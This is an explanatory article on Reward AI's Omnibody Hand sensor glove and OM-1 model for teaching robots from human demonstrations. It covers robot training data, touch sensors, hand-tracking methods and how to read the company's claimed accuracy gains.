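# Reward AI's sensor glove and OM-1 model for teaching robots from human movement

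## The announcement and the problem of robot training data

In September 2026, the startup Reward AI presented the Omnibody Hand and OM-1. The Omnibody Hand is a glove that records how a person's hand moves and what it touches. OM-1 is a machine-learning model that learns tasks from those recordings and then controls a robot. A person wears the glove while doing a job for a while, and a robot learns to do the same job from the recordings. Nobody programs the robot's movements or steers it by remote control.

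Darth Sahara (2026), in *Reward AI представила перчатку для обучения роботов на человеческих движениях*, reported on 17 September for the Russian technology site iXBT that OM-1 needs less than 30 minutes of recordings to learn a new task. This includes long sequences of steps and tasks that depend on contact. The same model runs on different robots, from industrial arms to humanoids, without earlier training on the robot itself. In *Рукавичка замість коду*, published the same day on the Ukrainian site Gagadget, Дорошенко contrasts the system with the two usual methods, which are writing out every movement in code or keeping operators in virtual-reality headsets for hours.

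Reward AI published a blog post and a video, "OM-1: Frontier Robot Intelligence Learned Firsthand from Humans". Neither journalist names the company's founders or investors, or gives a price or sale date for the glove. OpenMind's OM1, a software runtime for robots and AI agents, and AgiBot's *OmniHand 2025*, a robot hand, have similar names but are unrelated to Reward AI's products.

### Why robots lack training data

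Half an hour of recordings is worth announcing only because robotics is short of them. Developers of language models had a much easier time finding training data, because any passage of text can serve as an example. The developer feeds in the beginning, the model predicts what comes next, and the developer measures how far the prediction is from the real continuation. Cutting one passage at different points yields many examples, and nobody has to label them.

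In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the largest models today train on tens of trillions. He also cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of good, accessible text was around 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 used.

Robots have no such stock of data. People wrote the web for their own purposes, but its text was already in the form a language model needs. People also plug in cables, fold shirts and open jars every day, but most of these movements go unrecorded, and video doesn't capture the forces behind them. The robotics company Skild AI told the trade publication The Robot Report, "There is no Internet of robotics". Xiaomi (2026), which in July introduced a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings,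 says scarce data has been the main limit on how far such models could grow.

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. A demonstration is a recording of a person carrying out a task, kept as training data, and imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In behavioral cloning, the version Potter describes, each moment of a recording becomes a training example. The policy receives the sensor readings from that moment and predicts the next action, such as a set of joint angles. The training program compares the prediction with the action that actually followed and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the difference.

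Let o_t be what the sensors registered at moment t, a_t the action that followed, and π_θ a policy with parameters θ. In a simple case, training adjusts θ to minimize the average of ‖π_θ(o_t) − a_t‖² over all recorded moments, though other measures of the difference would also work. Every o_t needs its a_t, and much of the trouble with robot data comes from recordings that contain only one of the two.

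Cost is also a problem, because imitation learning normally starts afresh with each job. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard methods require either new demonstrations or a hand-designed reward for every new task. A factory that relies on demonstrations therefore has to pay for new ones when its product changes.

*KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robotics company Humanoid, describes another, subtler problem. A policy works from much less information than the person it imitates, who remembers more, can think for longer and may have a different view of the scene. If the recording omits the real reason for an action, the policy can learn to rely on a visible detail that merely tends to accompany it. The policy then performs well in familiar scenes but fails when that detail is no longer a reliable cue. A good recording should therefore include the information the person relied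 on, which for work with the hands is often touch.

### Four sources of demonstrations

People plug network cables into sockets routinely, but the task is awkward for a machine. A person turns the plug the right way round between the fingertips, feels it catch on the rim of the socket, shifts it a little and pushes until it clicks. Much of what guides the last centimetre is invisible, because the hand covers the plug and the useful signals are forces. Óbuda University's *REACH*, a Hungarian project to build an exoskeleton glove, is based on the observation that jobs such as inserting fragile connectors remain hard to automate. The chip maker Analog Devices notes that a connector produces a characteristic impulse as it clicks fully into place, which an accelerometer in the hand can pick up.

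**Teleoperation** means steering a robot remotely, often to record training data. In the cable example, the operator moves a set of controls, the robot's gripper carries the plug to the socket, and a computer logs the robot's joint angles and the camera images. The recording suits the robot well because the robot made every movement in it, so a_t is already a robot action.

Each teleoperated demonstration ties up a robot as well as a person. Operators also often cannot feel what the gripper touches, as Potter points out, so they have to tell from the picture when the plug catches on the rim. Potter believes only a fraction of all teleoperated data ends up being useful. According to The Robot Report, the Seoul company RLWRLD uses recordings of people for fine movements within the hand that teleoperation cannot capture. Rolling the plug over between the fingertips is plausibly one of these.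 The REACH glove is meant to address the lack of touch by sending contact forces from the robot back to the operator's hand.

**Handheld grippers** let people record demonstrations without a robot. The person holds or wears a robot-style gripper and does the task with it while cameras record. The version in *A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need* (2026) is a printed mechanical device, worn on the hand, that costs $22 and contains no electronics. A single $122 camera on the wearer's head can track printed markers on the gripper to determine its position and how far its jaws are open. On one task, a collector recorded 2.0 to 3.1 demonstrations a minute this way, compared with 1.6 by teleoperation. The larger advantage is probably that any number of people can record at once without waiting for a robot.

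Several companies have trained robot models on recordings of this kind. Xiaomi uses them for pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before a model learns a particular task, and then adds a modest amount of data from real robots. Generalist trained the base model in *GEN-1* without any robot data, using data from low-cost devices that people wore while doing millions of activities. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the devices as wearable pincers.

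For the cable, a handheld gripper records the path of the plug, the width of the grip and the moment of release in a form that a robot with the same gripper can repeat. A purely mechanical gripper doesn't measure force, so the recording shows the plug pausing at the rim but not how hard the person pressed. The person also can't use most of their fingers, so they can't roll the plug over in the usual way and have to find a method that works with two jaws. That method is easier for the robot to copy, but it leaves out part of the human skill.

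**Sensor gloves**, such as the Omnibody Hand, let people use their own hands. In *GIFT* (2026), the wearer has a force sensor on each fingertip, calibrated in newtons, and a sensor along each finger that measures how far it curls. A camera on the head films the scene, all the signals share one time axis, and no robot needs to be present. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) used more elaborate equipment. Its collectors wore pressure-sensing gloves under finger-tracking gloves, along with trackers to locate the wrists and cameras on the head and each wrist. Each pressure glove took readings at 360 points, 60 times a second.

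If someone plugged in a cable while wearing the sensor glove, it would record how hard they squeezed the plug, the rise in pressure as the plug met the rim of the socket, and the change as it went fully in. The direction of the force may also matter, since a plug that jams at an angle pushes sideways against the fingers. The glove in *OSMO* (2025) measures both this sideways force and direct pressure at the fingertips and across the palm.

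A glove can also get in the way of the hand it measures. According to *Tactus* (2026), no existing wearable let people move naturally while it measured calibrated fingertip force and tracked the hand even when an object hid the fingers. The glove described in the paper keeps the layers at the fingertip to a total thickness of 1.5 mm.

The action a_t in a glove recording is a human hand's, not a robot's. The two are separated by the embodiment gap, the differences in shape, movement, sensing and appearance between a human body and a robot, or between two robots. People disagree about how serious this gap is. Y Combinator's startup profile *Origami Robotics* describes it as too large for any policy to learn useful skills across it, but Origami has an interest in that view because it is designing its own robot hand together with a matching glove. DexTouch-WM reduces the sensing part of the gap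 by mounting the same layout of pressure sensors on the robot's hand as on the person's.

**Video of people** is the easiest of the four to get in bulk. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that the startup Memories.ai pays gig workers to film physical work from their own point of view, and that its customers include three frontier AI labs. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, uses internet-scale video (1X, 2026).

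A video of someone plugging in the cable shows the hand, the plug and the socket, but not the force applied. Software has to estimate the position of the fingers from the images, which give it the least information when the hand closes around the plug, just as the task becomes difficult. People can film in any number of homes and offices, so video supplies plenty of observations (o_t), but the actions (a_t) mostly have to be inferred. Developers tend to get the missing action data from other sources. 1X fine-tunes on data from its robots, and Skild AI adds practice in physics simulations.

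### From the glove to the robot

Reward AI is in effect betting that touch data and an accurate record of the hand are more useful than data recorded on the robot, and that software can handle the embodiment gap afterwards. Darth Sahara describes the order in which the data travels.

The glove's touch sensors, proximity sensors and cameras record the hand's approach to an object, the contact, the force and the type of grip. A tracking system then locates the hand by combining two methods. Visual-inertial tracking estimates position and orientation from camera images and motion sensors, and electromagnetic tracking estimates them from the magnetic field of a nearby transmitter.

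OM-1 takes in images, touch signals, the distance between the fingers and the path of the hand. It outputs the direction and speed of movement, the force, and the timing of key events such as grasping. For the cable, the output might specify how fast to move towards the socket, how hard to press and when to release. When the robot works alone, no one is wearing the glove, so the images and touch signals presumably come from sensors on the robot.

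A separate program called the control layer converts these commands into motor commands for the particular robot, because an industrial arm and a humanoid need quite different motor commands to push in the same plug. Reward AI trained the control layer in simulation by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error against a numerical reward. It runs at a high frequency regardless of OM-1's speed, smooths the transitions between successive predictions, and compensates for delays, outside disturbances and the robot's dynamics.

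## What the glove senses when a hand touches an object

The Omnibody Hand carries cameras, proximity sensors and tactile sensors. As a hand reaches for an object, the cameras are useful mainly during the approach and the proximity sensors over the last few centimetres. Once the fingers touch the object, the tactile sensors measure contact, pressure or force on the surface. Darth Sahara and Дорошенко both list these sensors and say the cameras have a global shutter. The number of sensors and their positions on the hand are unpublished. So is the physics behind the touch and proximity sensors, which could use any of several common designs.

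### The approach

Most cheap cameras, including those in phones, have a rolling shutter. The image sensor exposes and reads its rows one after another, so the bottom of the picture shows a slightly later moment than the top. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds and a hand crosses the view at 1 metre per second, a brisk but ordinary reach, the hand moves 1 m/s × 0.02 s = 20 mm between the first row and the last, about the width of a thumb. A hand that fills a quarter of the rows is distorted by a quarter as much, but 5 mm is still far too much for lining up a plug with a socket.

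Turning the wrist may be worse for a camera on the glove itself. At 200 degrees per second, the camera turns 4 degrees during the same readout, which makes the whole scene lean or stretch in the picture, regardless of its distance.

A global shutter exposes every row at the same instant, so shapes aren't distorted by movement and the whole image shows a single moment. This makes the image easier to match with the other sensors' readings and to use for tracking the hand. Motion still causes blur, since a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2 mm during a 2 ms exposure. Each pixel also has to store its charge until the electronics read it, and the storage circuitry takes up space that could otherwise collect light. Global-shutter cameras therefore tend to cost more and perform worse in dim rooms. Like other cameras, they can't capture an object once the fingers close around it and hide it.

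A proximity sensor can cover some of that gap because it measures the distance to a surface without touching it. A common type shines infrared light and measures how much comes back. For a surface that fills the beam, the returned intensity is roughly I = kρ/d², where d is the distance, ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects and k is a constant of the sensor. The sensor outputs only I, so it can't distinguish a near, dark surface from a far, pale one. For example, a surface at 20 mm gives the same reading as one four times as reflective at 40 mm.

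Time-of-flight sensors avoid most of this problem by measuring distance directly from the time light takes to return. The timing must be precise, because light takes only about 67 picoseconds to reach an object 10 mm away and come back. Both designs have trouble with glass and polished metal, which let the light through or reflect it away from the sensor.

A capacitive proximity sensor puts a voltage on a small electrode and measures how a nearby object changes the charge the electrode holds. It works in the dark and at very short range. But it responds strongly to metal and to anything containing a lot of water, including the wearer's other fingers, and only weakly to a thin plastic lid.

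Timing is probably the most useful information a proximity sensor provides for training a robot. A distance that falls from 40 mm to zero shows when the fingers began to close and whether the person slowed down before contact. OM-1 has to predict when events such as grasping happen, so its training data need to mark those moments somehow. A proximity sensor facing another finger could also measure the distance between the fingers, which is one of OM-1's inputs, though a camera or a bend sensor could do that too.

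### Contact and grip

An object can exert normal force on a fingertip, which presses straight into the skin, and shear, which pulls sideways along it. When someone holds a cup, the squeeze is normal force and the cup's weight produces shear. The cup slips when the shear exceeds the normal force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, so a sensor that measures both forces can give some warning of a slip.

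**Resistive sensors** are among the thinnest. They contain a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, and the electronics read that resistance at many points. *DexTouch-WM* uses gloves of this type. Training used 320 of each glove's 360 points, with 16 on each of the five fingertips (a 4 × 4 patch) and 240 on the palm (a 15 × 16 patch). At 60 readings a second, the gloves can follow a squeeze but are probably too slow to capture the click of a connector in detail. Resistive sensors also typically measure only normal force, as *OSMO* points out, so they miss the sideways pull of a cup or a jammed plug.

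Recordings from such a glove can still help a model predict a robot's contacts. *DexTouch-WM* trained a model to predict the camera images and pressure readings that would follow from a planned movement, using a fixed 5 hours of robot data and varying amounts of human recordings of different tasks. Adding 100 hours of human data raised the overlap between predicted and actual contact areas on the robot hand from 0.42 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding 10 hours made almost no difference.

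But better prediction didn't reliably produce better control. The team used equal numbers of human and robot recordings to adapt the model to four new tasks, then generated artificial demonstrations with it. When these replaced half of the real demonstrations in training, all three policies scored lower on average.

A **capacitive touch sensor** has two conductive layers with something soft between them. Its capacitance is proportional to A/d, where A is the area of the layers and d is the gap between them, so it rises when a press narrows the gap. *TacPrint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a capacitive fingertip that costs about $50, straps on with Velcro and adds 7.8 mm to the finger. Its silicone skin has 24 small bumps on the inside, each over one sensing point.

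A neural network turns nine successive sets of readings into a 35 × 26 pixel map of how deeply the object has pressed into the silicone. In 40 controlled presses, the depth at the centre of contact was wrong by 0.085 mm on average. Calculating force from depth also requires knowing how stiff the silicone is.

Contacts near the edge of the pad are harder to locate. Liu and colleagues put two of the sensors on a robot gripper, which had to centre its grip on a rounded object before lifting it. When the robot used the 24 raw readings, it succeeded in only 9 of 20 trials that began with contact near the edge, because the estimated centre of contact tended to drift towards the middle of the pad. With the reconstructed map, it succeeded in 17 of 20.

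**Magnetic sensors** can measure both shear and normal force while staying fairly thin. *OSMO* spreads 12 of them over the fingertips and palm, each with a patch of silicone filled with magnetic particles. Pressing or dragging the patch moves the particles, and chips underneath measure the change in the magnetic field along three axes. The sensors measure forces from 0.3 to 80 newtons.

The weakness of this design is that each sensor also picks up the magnetic fields of neighbouring patches. A force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, changes the field by around 300 microtesla. When the designers used one unshielded chip per sensor and moved the fingers without touching anything, the noise at the thumb averaged 157 microtesla, or about half a newton. They reduced the noise to 74 microtesla by adding a thin metal shield and a second chip, whose reading could be subtracted from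 that of the first.

Magnetic touch sensors would also have to work alongside the Omnibody Hand's electromagnetic tracking. That seems feasible. The *OSMO* sensors worked with a commercial finger-tracking glove without interference because the two systems operate at different frequencies.

**Optical sensors** have a small camera behind a soft gel and calculate forces from how the gel's surface moves. They give the finest spatial detail of the four designs, but the camera needs room behind the gel, which makes the sensor bulky for a fingertip.

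### What touch adds to video

The glove's hardware is justified largely because a camera usually can't show how hard someone is pressing. A rigid 300 g cup weighs about 3 newtons. If someone holds it between a thumb and one finger with a coefficient of friction μ of 0.5, friction on the two sides together has to carry the weight W, so the thumb and finger must each press with at least N = W/(2μ) = 3 newtons. One person might press with 3.5 newtons and another with 15, but the two videos would look almost identical because their fingers would be in practically the same place and the cup wouldn't move in either case. A firm grip flattens the fingertips a little more, but the cup hides most of that. Soft objects are easier to judge because they change shape.

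A robot that copies only the positions of the fingers has the same problem. If its fingertips stop exactly at the surface of the cup, they apply no force. Liu and colleagues saw this when they had a robot hand replay a person's movements. They had used visual markers to track the person's fingertips while the person picked up fruit and wiped a whiteboard. The robot's fingers reached the fruit but didn't hold it firmly enough to lift it, and on the whiteboard the robot lost the eraser during the first stroke. The success rate was 0% on both tasks.

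They then used the touch recordings to correct the replay. Wherever the person had pressed into the sensor, the robot moved its fingertip further inward. For fruit, each millimetre of measured depth added 5 mm of movement. Success rose to 95% for an apple, 100% for a mango, 80% for a peach and 90% for wiping.

This is a large effect, but it's hard to tell how much of it came from the touch data. Liu and colleagues chose the size of the correction by trial and error, with different values for fruit and for wiping. They also didn't test a robot that squeezed by a fixed extra amount, which might have picked up much of the fruit too.

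*OSMO* more closely tests what a touch glove can do for a learned policy. The task was to wipe marker off a whiteboard with a sponge, which requires steady pressure. People wearing the glove recorded all 140 demonstrations, about two hours in total, while a fixed camera filmed them. None were recorded with a robot. Software estimated the hand's position from the images and converted it into joint positions for a robot arm and hand, a step called retargeting.

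For the test, the robot hand wore the same glove, the camera stayed in the same place, and each trial began with the sponge already against the fingertips. The researchers used only the five fingertip sensors because the palm plays no part in this task. They compared three policies over 12 trials each, and measured the average share of the marker that each one erased:

| Information available to the policy | Marker erased |
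|---|---|
| The robot's own joint positions | 27% |
| Joint positions and camera images | 56% |
| Joint positions, camera images and touch | 72% |

The paper calls the last figure a 72% success rate, but it is the average percentage of marker removed, not the percentage of trials that succeeded. The results also varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of 27 to 32 percentage points. Twelve trials per policy are too few to establish a 16-point difference with much confidence.

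The kinds of failure are probably more informative. The policies without touch data often pressed too lightly or unevenly, or lost hold of the sponge, and these failures disappeared when the policy had touch data. All three policies, including the one with touch data, left parts of the pattern unwiped, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors in hand tracking, retargeting and camera calibration.

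### How the hardware changes the touch it records

Wearing sensors slightly changes how a person touches things. If a sensor makes the fingertip thicker, the wearer may hold a small object further down the finger or avoid certain grips. The sensors then accurately record an altered movement, and nothing in the data shows that it was altered.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *From Wearable Interfaces to Dexterous Policies*. They used an exoskeleton, a rigid frame worn on the hand with joints that correspond to those of a particular robot hand. The thumb, index finger and middle finger each had a magnetic touch pad that measured three-axis force at 120 points, about 59 times a second.

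The first version followed an openly released design called DexUMI. Its fingertip housing stuck out about 5.5 mm beyond the touch pad. In the second version, the researchers trimmed the housing roughly flush with the pad. They also gave the fingers more room, tightened the thumb holder, rounded the thumb linkage and reduced the weight on the hand from 994 g to 839 g. They kept the same touch pads, calibration, robot and method of turning finger movements into robot commands, so any change in the data had to come from how people moved and touched things in the new frame.

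Twenty people tried both versions without knowing which was the new one. Their average rating of physical demand fell from 11.0 to 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Comfort rose from 2.0 to 3.5 out of 5.

The touch data also changed, in a different way for each task. When people twisted the lid of a jar, the average centre of thumb contact moved by 8.6 mm, roughly half the width of a fingertip. A simple classifier could identify almost perfectly which version a person had worn from the location of contact. When people opened an egg carton, the main change was that the index finger registered contact for 18% of the recording, up from 9%. When someone gripped the thin handle of a soldering tool, the old housing hit the handle before the pad could reach it, so the pad would have measured nothing while the person held the tool.

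Tian and colleagues then trained policies on equal numbers of demonstrations from the two versions and ran each policy 20 times on the same robot. Some policies received only a yes-or-no contact signal for each finger. Others received the location of contact on each pad and the total force on each fingertip.

| Task | Touch data given to the policy | Success, old version | Success, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
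| Twisting a lid | Contact only | 15% | 40% |
| Twisting a lid | Location and force | 35% | 55% |
| Opening an egg carton | Contact only | 40% | 60% |
| Opening an egg carton | Location and force | 65% | 80% |

Average success across the four comparisons rose from 39% to 59% with the new version. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013), but the researchers trained only one policy for each condition, so some of it could be due to luck in training. They also changed several parts of the frame at once and can't say which changes helped.

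It isn't clear that better touch data caused the improvement, either. The new version helped policies that used the yes-or-no signal at least as much as those that used detailed touch data. People may have moved better in a more comfortable frame, and the policies may have learned from that.

Across six comparisons, including two further tasks recorded only with the new version, policies that received the location and force of contact succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 35% for those that received contact alone. One of the extra tasks was pushing a USB stick into a hub, which is similar to plugging in a network cable. Success on that task rose only from 20% to 30%, even though the researchers counted loose insertions as successes. They note that play and friction in the robot hand's joints limit how precisely it can place its fingertips, and better touch data from the person wouldn't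 fix that.

A soft glove probably restricts the fingers much less than an 839 g frame, so the shifts Tian and colleagues found may be larger than those the Omnibody Hand causes. The wearer still feels less through a layer of glove and may squeeze harder to be safe. The layer also has its own friction. In the cup example, a covering with half the friction of bare skin doubles the force needed to hold the cup, and the sensors record that larger force. It would be the right force for a robot with the same covering on its fingers, like the one in *OSMO*, but a robot with grippier rubber fingertips would squeeze harder than it needed to.

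## Tracking the hand through space

The glove's touch sensors measure how hard a person pressed, but teaching a robot also requires the hand's position and orientation. A tracking system estimates these many times a second, and the estimates become the actions a_t that the policy learns to reproduce. If the tracker places the hand 8 mm to the left of its true position while someone plugs in a cable, the recording puts the successful insertion 8 mm to the left of the socket, and training pushes the policy towards the same error.

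Reward AI combines visual-inertial tracking with electromagnetic tracking. Neither Darth Sahara nor Дорошенко reports where the magnetic transmitter sits, which cameras the system uses or how the software merges the two estimates. Both methods are well established, though, and their main strengths and weaknesses come from their underlying physics.

### How tracking errors affect training

OM-1's outputs include the direction and speed of movement, which must be calculated from differences between successive positions. If p_t is the true position of the hand and e_t is the tracking error, the recorded movement is (p_{t+1} − p_t) + (e_{t+1} − e_t). A constant error cancels out, although it still matters when the software compares the hand's position with that of an object located another way. Errors that change between readings don't cancel. If each reading has an independent error of 3 mm,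 the difference between two readings has an error of √2 × 3 = 4.2 mm. At 30 readings per second, a hand moving at 0.1 m/s travels only 3.3 mm between readings, so the error would be larger than the movement. Real trackers do better because neighbouring readings tend to have similar errors and software can smooth the path.

Random errors also partly average out over many demonstrations, but the policy learns errors that recur at the same point in the task. Timing errors can recur in the same way. If the tracker's clock runs 20 ms behind the cameras' clock, a hand moving at 1 m/s appears 20 mm from where the image shows it. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a wearable gripper that records demonstrations and triggers all its sensors with one electrical signal. This keeps the offset under 40 microseconds, or 0.04 mm at the same speed.

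Bad tracking harms policies. *Imitating What Works* (2026) trained robots on the paths of objects in videos of people, and used a simulator to discard paths that a robot couldn't follow with any grasp. Without this filter, some badly tracked paths stayed in the training data and the policies performed worse. Most of the discarded paths were bad because of motion blur or because something hid the object.

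OM-1 also receives the path of the hand as an input, where noise has a different effect. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robots on noisy readings of an object's position. The demonstrators steered towards the object, so the robot's own position already gave a rough estimate of where the object was. The policies learned to combine this estimate with the reading, weighting the reading by α = V/(V + s²), where V is the variance of the estimate's error and s² is the variance of the reading's noise. If both have a typical error of 10 mm, α is 0.5, and a 10 mm change in the reading shifts the policy's aim by only 5 mm.

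Policies with a lower α succeeded less often, and the drop was steep for diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Malili used artificial noise and object positions, so the formula may not apply to hand paths. But the results suggest that a policy trained on poor tracking could keep underusing its position readings even when a robot supplies better ones.

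### Visual-inertial tracking

The visual part of the method relies on features, small patches of an image, such as corners or printed letters, that software can find again in the next image. When a camera moves sideways, nearby features shift across the picture more than distant ones. The software can use the shifts of many features to calculate how the camera turned and moved, and where each feature lies in the room.

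A single camera can't determine scale. A camera that moves 10 cm past a shelf produces the same images as one that moves 20 cm past a shelf twice as large and twice as far away.

The inertial part uses a gyroscope and an accelerometer. The gyroscope measures how fast the device is rotating, and adding up its readings gives the orientation. The accelerometer measures acceleration but also responds to gravity, so the software uses the orientation to subtract gravity. It then updates the velocity v and position p over each short interval Δt from the remaining acceleration a:

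v_new = v + aΔt

p_new = p + vΔt + ½aΔt²

The result is in metres, which supplies the missing scale. As *PIVO* (2017) points out, inertial sensors also keep working when something blocks the camera.

The software uses the inertial readings to predict where each feature should appear in the next image, then compares that prediction with where the feature actually appears. It uses the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and orientation, as well as its estimate of each inertial sensor's bias, a small error that stays roughly constant from one reading to the next.

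If the images stop being useful, nothing corrects the remaining bias. A constant acceleration bias b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With b = 0.02 m/s², the error is 2.5 mm after half a second, 1 cm after one second and 4 cm after two. An orientation estimate that is off by just 0.12 degrees causes a bias of about this size, because the software then subtracts gravity in the wrong direction.

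Fast movement can easily cause such a gap. In *Extended Preintegration for Relative State Estimation of Leader-Follower Platform*, a 2023 paper on tracking one moving device from another, a headset's cameras tracked a virtual-reality controller moving in circles of 20 cm radius. The controller travelled at only about 0.4 m/s, but the images blurred and the cameras lost it twice, for 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. With the bias above, the position error would reach 5 mm in the first gap and 17 mm in the second.

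Cameras mounted on the hand have further problems. The tracking calculation treats the surroundings as stationary, but a held object moves with the camera and may fill much of the picture, which can make a moving hand seem still. *TouchGuide* (2026) found obvious outliers in paths from a camera-tracked handheld gripper when it was close to a tabletop or in front of backgrounds with few distinctive features, both of which are common in manipulation.

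*HiFi-UMI* puts the tracking cameras on the person's head, which moves less than the hands and has a clearer view. The cameras locate the head in the room and track a cube of printed markers attached to each hand. The average position error is 3 mm within a typical workspace. Policies adapted to their tasks using only these recordings did about as well as policies adapted using teleoperation, with differences in success rate of −2.5, +3.1 and −0.6 percentage points across three models. Accurate recordings made without a robot can therefore be good enough, but the experiment didn't vary the accuracy, so it can't show how much the 3 mm accuracy mattered.

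*HiFi-UMI* also calculates the path after the recording has finished, so the software can use later images to correct earlier positions. In the two-second example, the camera would reveal the 4 cm error when it recovered. Simply spreading the correction evenly over the gap would leave a maximum error of 1 cm, halfway through. Any system that records training data can do this, but one that steers a robot live can't wait for the later images.

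### Electromagnetic tracking

In electromagnetic tracking, a transmitter passes alternating current through coils to produce a changing magnetic field, which induces voltages in the coils of a small receiver. Each device typically has three coils, with those in the transmitter set at right angles. Each pairing of a transmitter coil with a receiver coil gives a signal whose strength depends on the distance and angle between them. Software then finds the position and orientation that best fit the nine signals. A receiver on exactly the opposite side of the transmitter would give the same signal strengths, so the software also needs information about which side the hand is on.

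Magnetic tracking works in the dark and when the hand is behind or inside something, because low-frequency magnetic fields pass through skin, cloth and plastic. *A Systematic Review on Custom Data Gloves* (2024) notes that it also doesn't drift. Each reading gives a position relative to the transmitter without relying on earlier readings, so errors don't accumulate.

The main limitation is range. At distances well beyond the size of the coils, the field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance r leaves an eighth of the signal. Precision falls even faster. For a field B = k/r³, a small measurement error δB produces a distance error of δr = r⁴δB/(3k), so doubling the distance makes the error 16 times larger if δB stays the same. A tracker with 0.5 mm of noise at 30 cm would then have 8 mm at 60 cm. *MiDAS* (2026), which used a commercial tracker to record surgeons' hands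 at the controls of a surgical robot, gives the tracker's nominal range as 76 cm in any direction.

Metal distorts the magnetic field. The changing field induces circulating electric currents, called eddy currents, in materials such as aluminium and copper, and these produce their own magnetic field. Some steels also concentrate the field. Mittmann, Seitel and colleagues (2019), in *Navigierte Interventionen im Kopf- und Halsbereich*, tested a medical tracker with a standard protocol and found an average position error of 0.59 mm. One type of steel caused an error of 4.82 mm and another only 0.10 mm.

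This could matter for the network cable, because the socket may be in a metal rack. The distortion would then be worst in the last few centimetres, where the recording needs to be most accurate. It would also be about the same in every demonstration at that rack, so averaging the demonstrations wouldn't remove it.

A transmitter fixed to a table gives the hand's position in the room but limits the person to its range. A transmitter worn on the body moves with the person but gives the hand's position only relative to the body, so something else has to track the body. *Magnetic Field Based Hand Tracking* (2022) tested both arrangements, and in one test the average error for one volunteer exceeded 20 cm along two axes. The powered coil could instead go on the hand, but *μTouch* (2026) warns that a coil on a finger uses a lot of energy and can become hot enough to melt a printed plastic housing.

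### Combining the two estimates

The two methods mostly fail for different reasons. Blur and blocked views affect the cameras, while metal affects the magnetic field. Combining the methods should therefore help, and in a simple case we can calculate how much.

Suppose the visual-inertial estimate x₁ has random errors with a standard deviation σ₁ of 4 mm, and the electromagnetic estimate x₂ has a σ₂ of 3 mm. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/σ². The weights are 0.36 for x₁ and 0.64 for x₂, and the standard deviation of the result is

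σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = 1/√(1/16 + 1/9) = 2.4 mm

The average is more precise than either estimate because the errors often point in different directions and partly cancel.

The errors cancel less if they have a common cause. When the glove slips on the hand, both sensors move with it and both estimates are wrong by the same amount. A shared timing error shifts both estimates along the hand's path. If the software uses the cameras to locate a body-worn transmitter, errors in the visual tracking also affect the electromagnetic estimate. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the same weights give an error of 2.9 mm, hardly better than electromagnetic tracking alone. With perfect correlation, the error is 3.4 mm, which is worse than electromagnetic tracking alone.

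Fixed weights also work badly when only one estimate is off. If a steel rack shifts the electromagnetic estimate by 10 mm, the average shifts by 6.4 mm. The system needs to detect when an estimate is unreliable and reduce its weight. After two seconds without usable images, the visual-inertial estimate might have a standard deviation of 40 mm, and its weight should drop below 1%. Near the rack, the visual-inertial estimate should get most of the weight, provided the software detects the distortion.

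*VICON* (2026) applies this idea to tracking objects held in the hand. It gives less weight to degraded visual estimates and uses the hand's motion to follow the object while the fingers hide it. *AVI-HT* (2026) uses a neural network to combine images from the wearer's viewpoint with data from inertial sensors on a glove. Its advantage over simpler methods grows as more of the hand is hidden.

### The 60% reduction

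In Reward AI's high-speed tests, combining the two methods cut a mean position error by 60%, but it's unclear exactly which error. Darth Sahara's Russian phrase translates literally as "the mean error of migration of a given point", and Дорошенко uses the Ukrainian equivalent. The phrase may plausibly refer to how far the estimated position of a fixed point drifted when someone repeatedly returned the glove to it after moving quickly. It could also mean the error in following a moving target.

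Neither journalist states the error in millimetres, the speed of the hand or what the company compared the combination with. A 60% reduction could mean the error fell from 50 mm to 20 mm, still enough to miss a network socket, or from 5 mm to 2 mm, which a person or robot could probably correct by touch.

The percentage improvement also depends on the baseline. In the example above, the 2.4 mm error is 40% lower than the 4 mm error of visual-inertial tracking, but only 20% lower than the error of electromagnetic tracking. The most natural baseline is visual-inertial tracking alone, because it struggles with fast movement. Against that baseline, simple averaging of independent errors would produce a 60% reduction only if the electromagnetic errors were at most about 0.44 times as large as the visual-inertial errors.

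A lower mean error also doesn't show whether ordinary tracking became more precise or large failures became rarer. If the original tracker were off by 2 mm 95% of the time and by 62 mm the other 5%, when blur made it lose track, its mean error would be 5 mm. A second sensor that only prevented those failures would reduce the mean to 2 mm, a 60% reduction, without making ordinary tracking more precise. This would still be valuable, because a few large jumps can spoil a demonstration.

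For a rough sense of scale, *HiFi-UMI* lists position errors of about 6 mm for the original Universal Manipulation Interface, a widely copied handheld gripper, and about 10 mm for a successor called FastUMI, but notes that the developers measured them under different conditions. Cutting those errors by 60% would give 2.4 to 4 mm. The Omnibody Hand's error could be well outside that range, particularly at high speed. The improvement may be smaller during slow, careful work, such as the last stage of inserting a plug, when blur is less of a problem.

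### External trackers, finger gloves and the MIT wristband

Many laboratories avoid these difficulties by installing tracking equipment in the room. In HTC's Vive system, base stations sweep infrared light across the space, and a small tracker calculates its position from when the light hits its sensors. *UMI-3D* (2026) describes this kind of tracking as robust and accurate to within millimetres in controlled environments. *RDT2* (2026) used Vive trackers for its handheld grippers. However, the base stations need a clear line of sight, and someone has to set them up at every site, which is inconvenient for recording people at work in many places.

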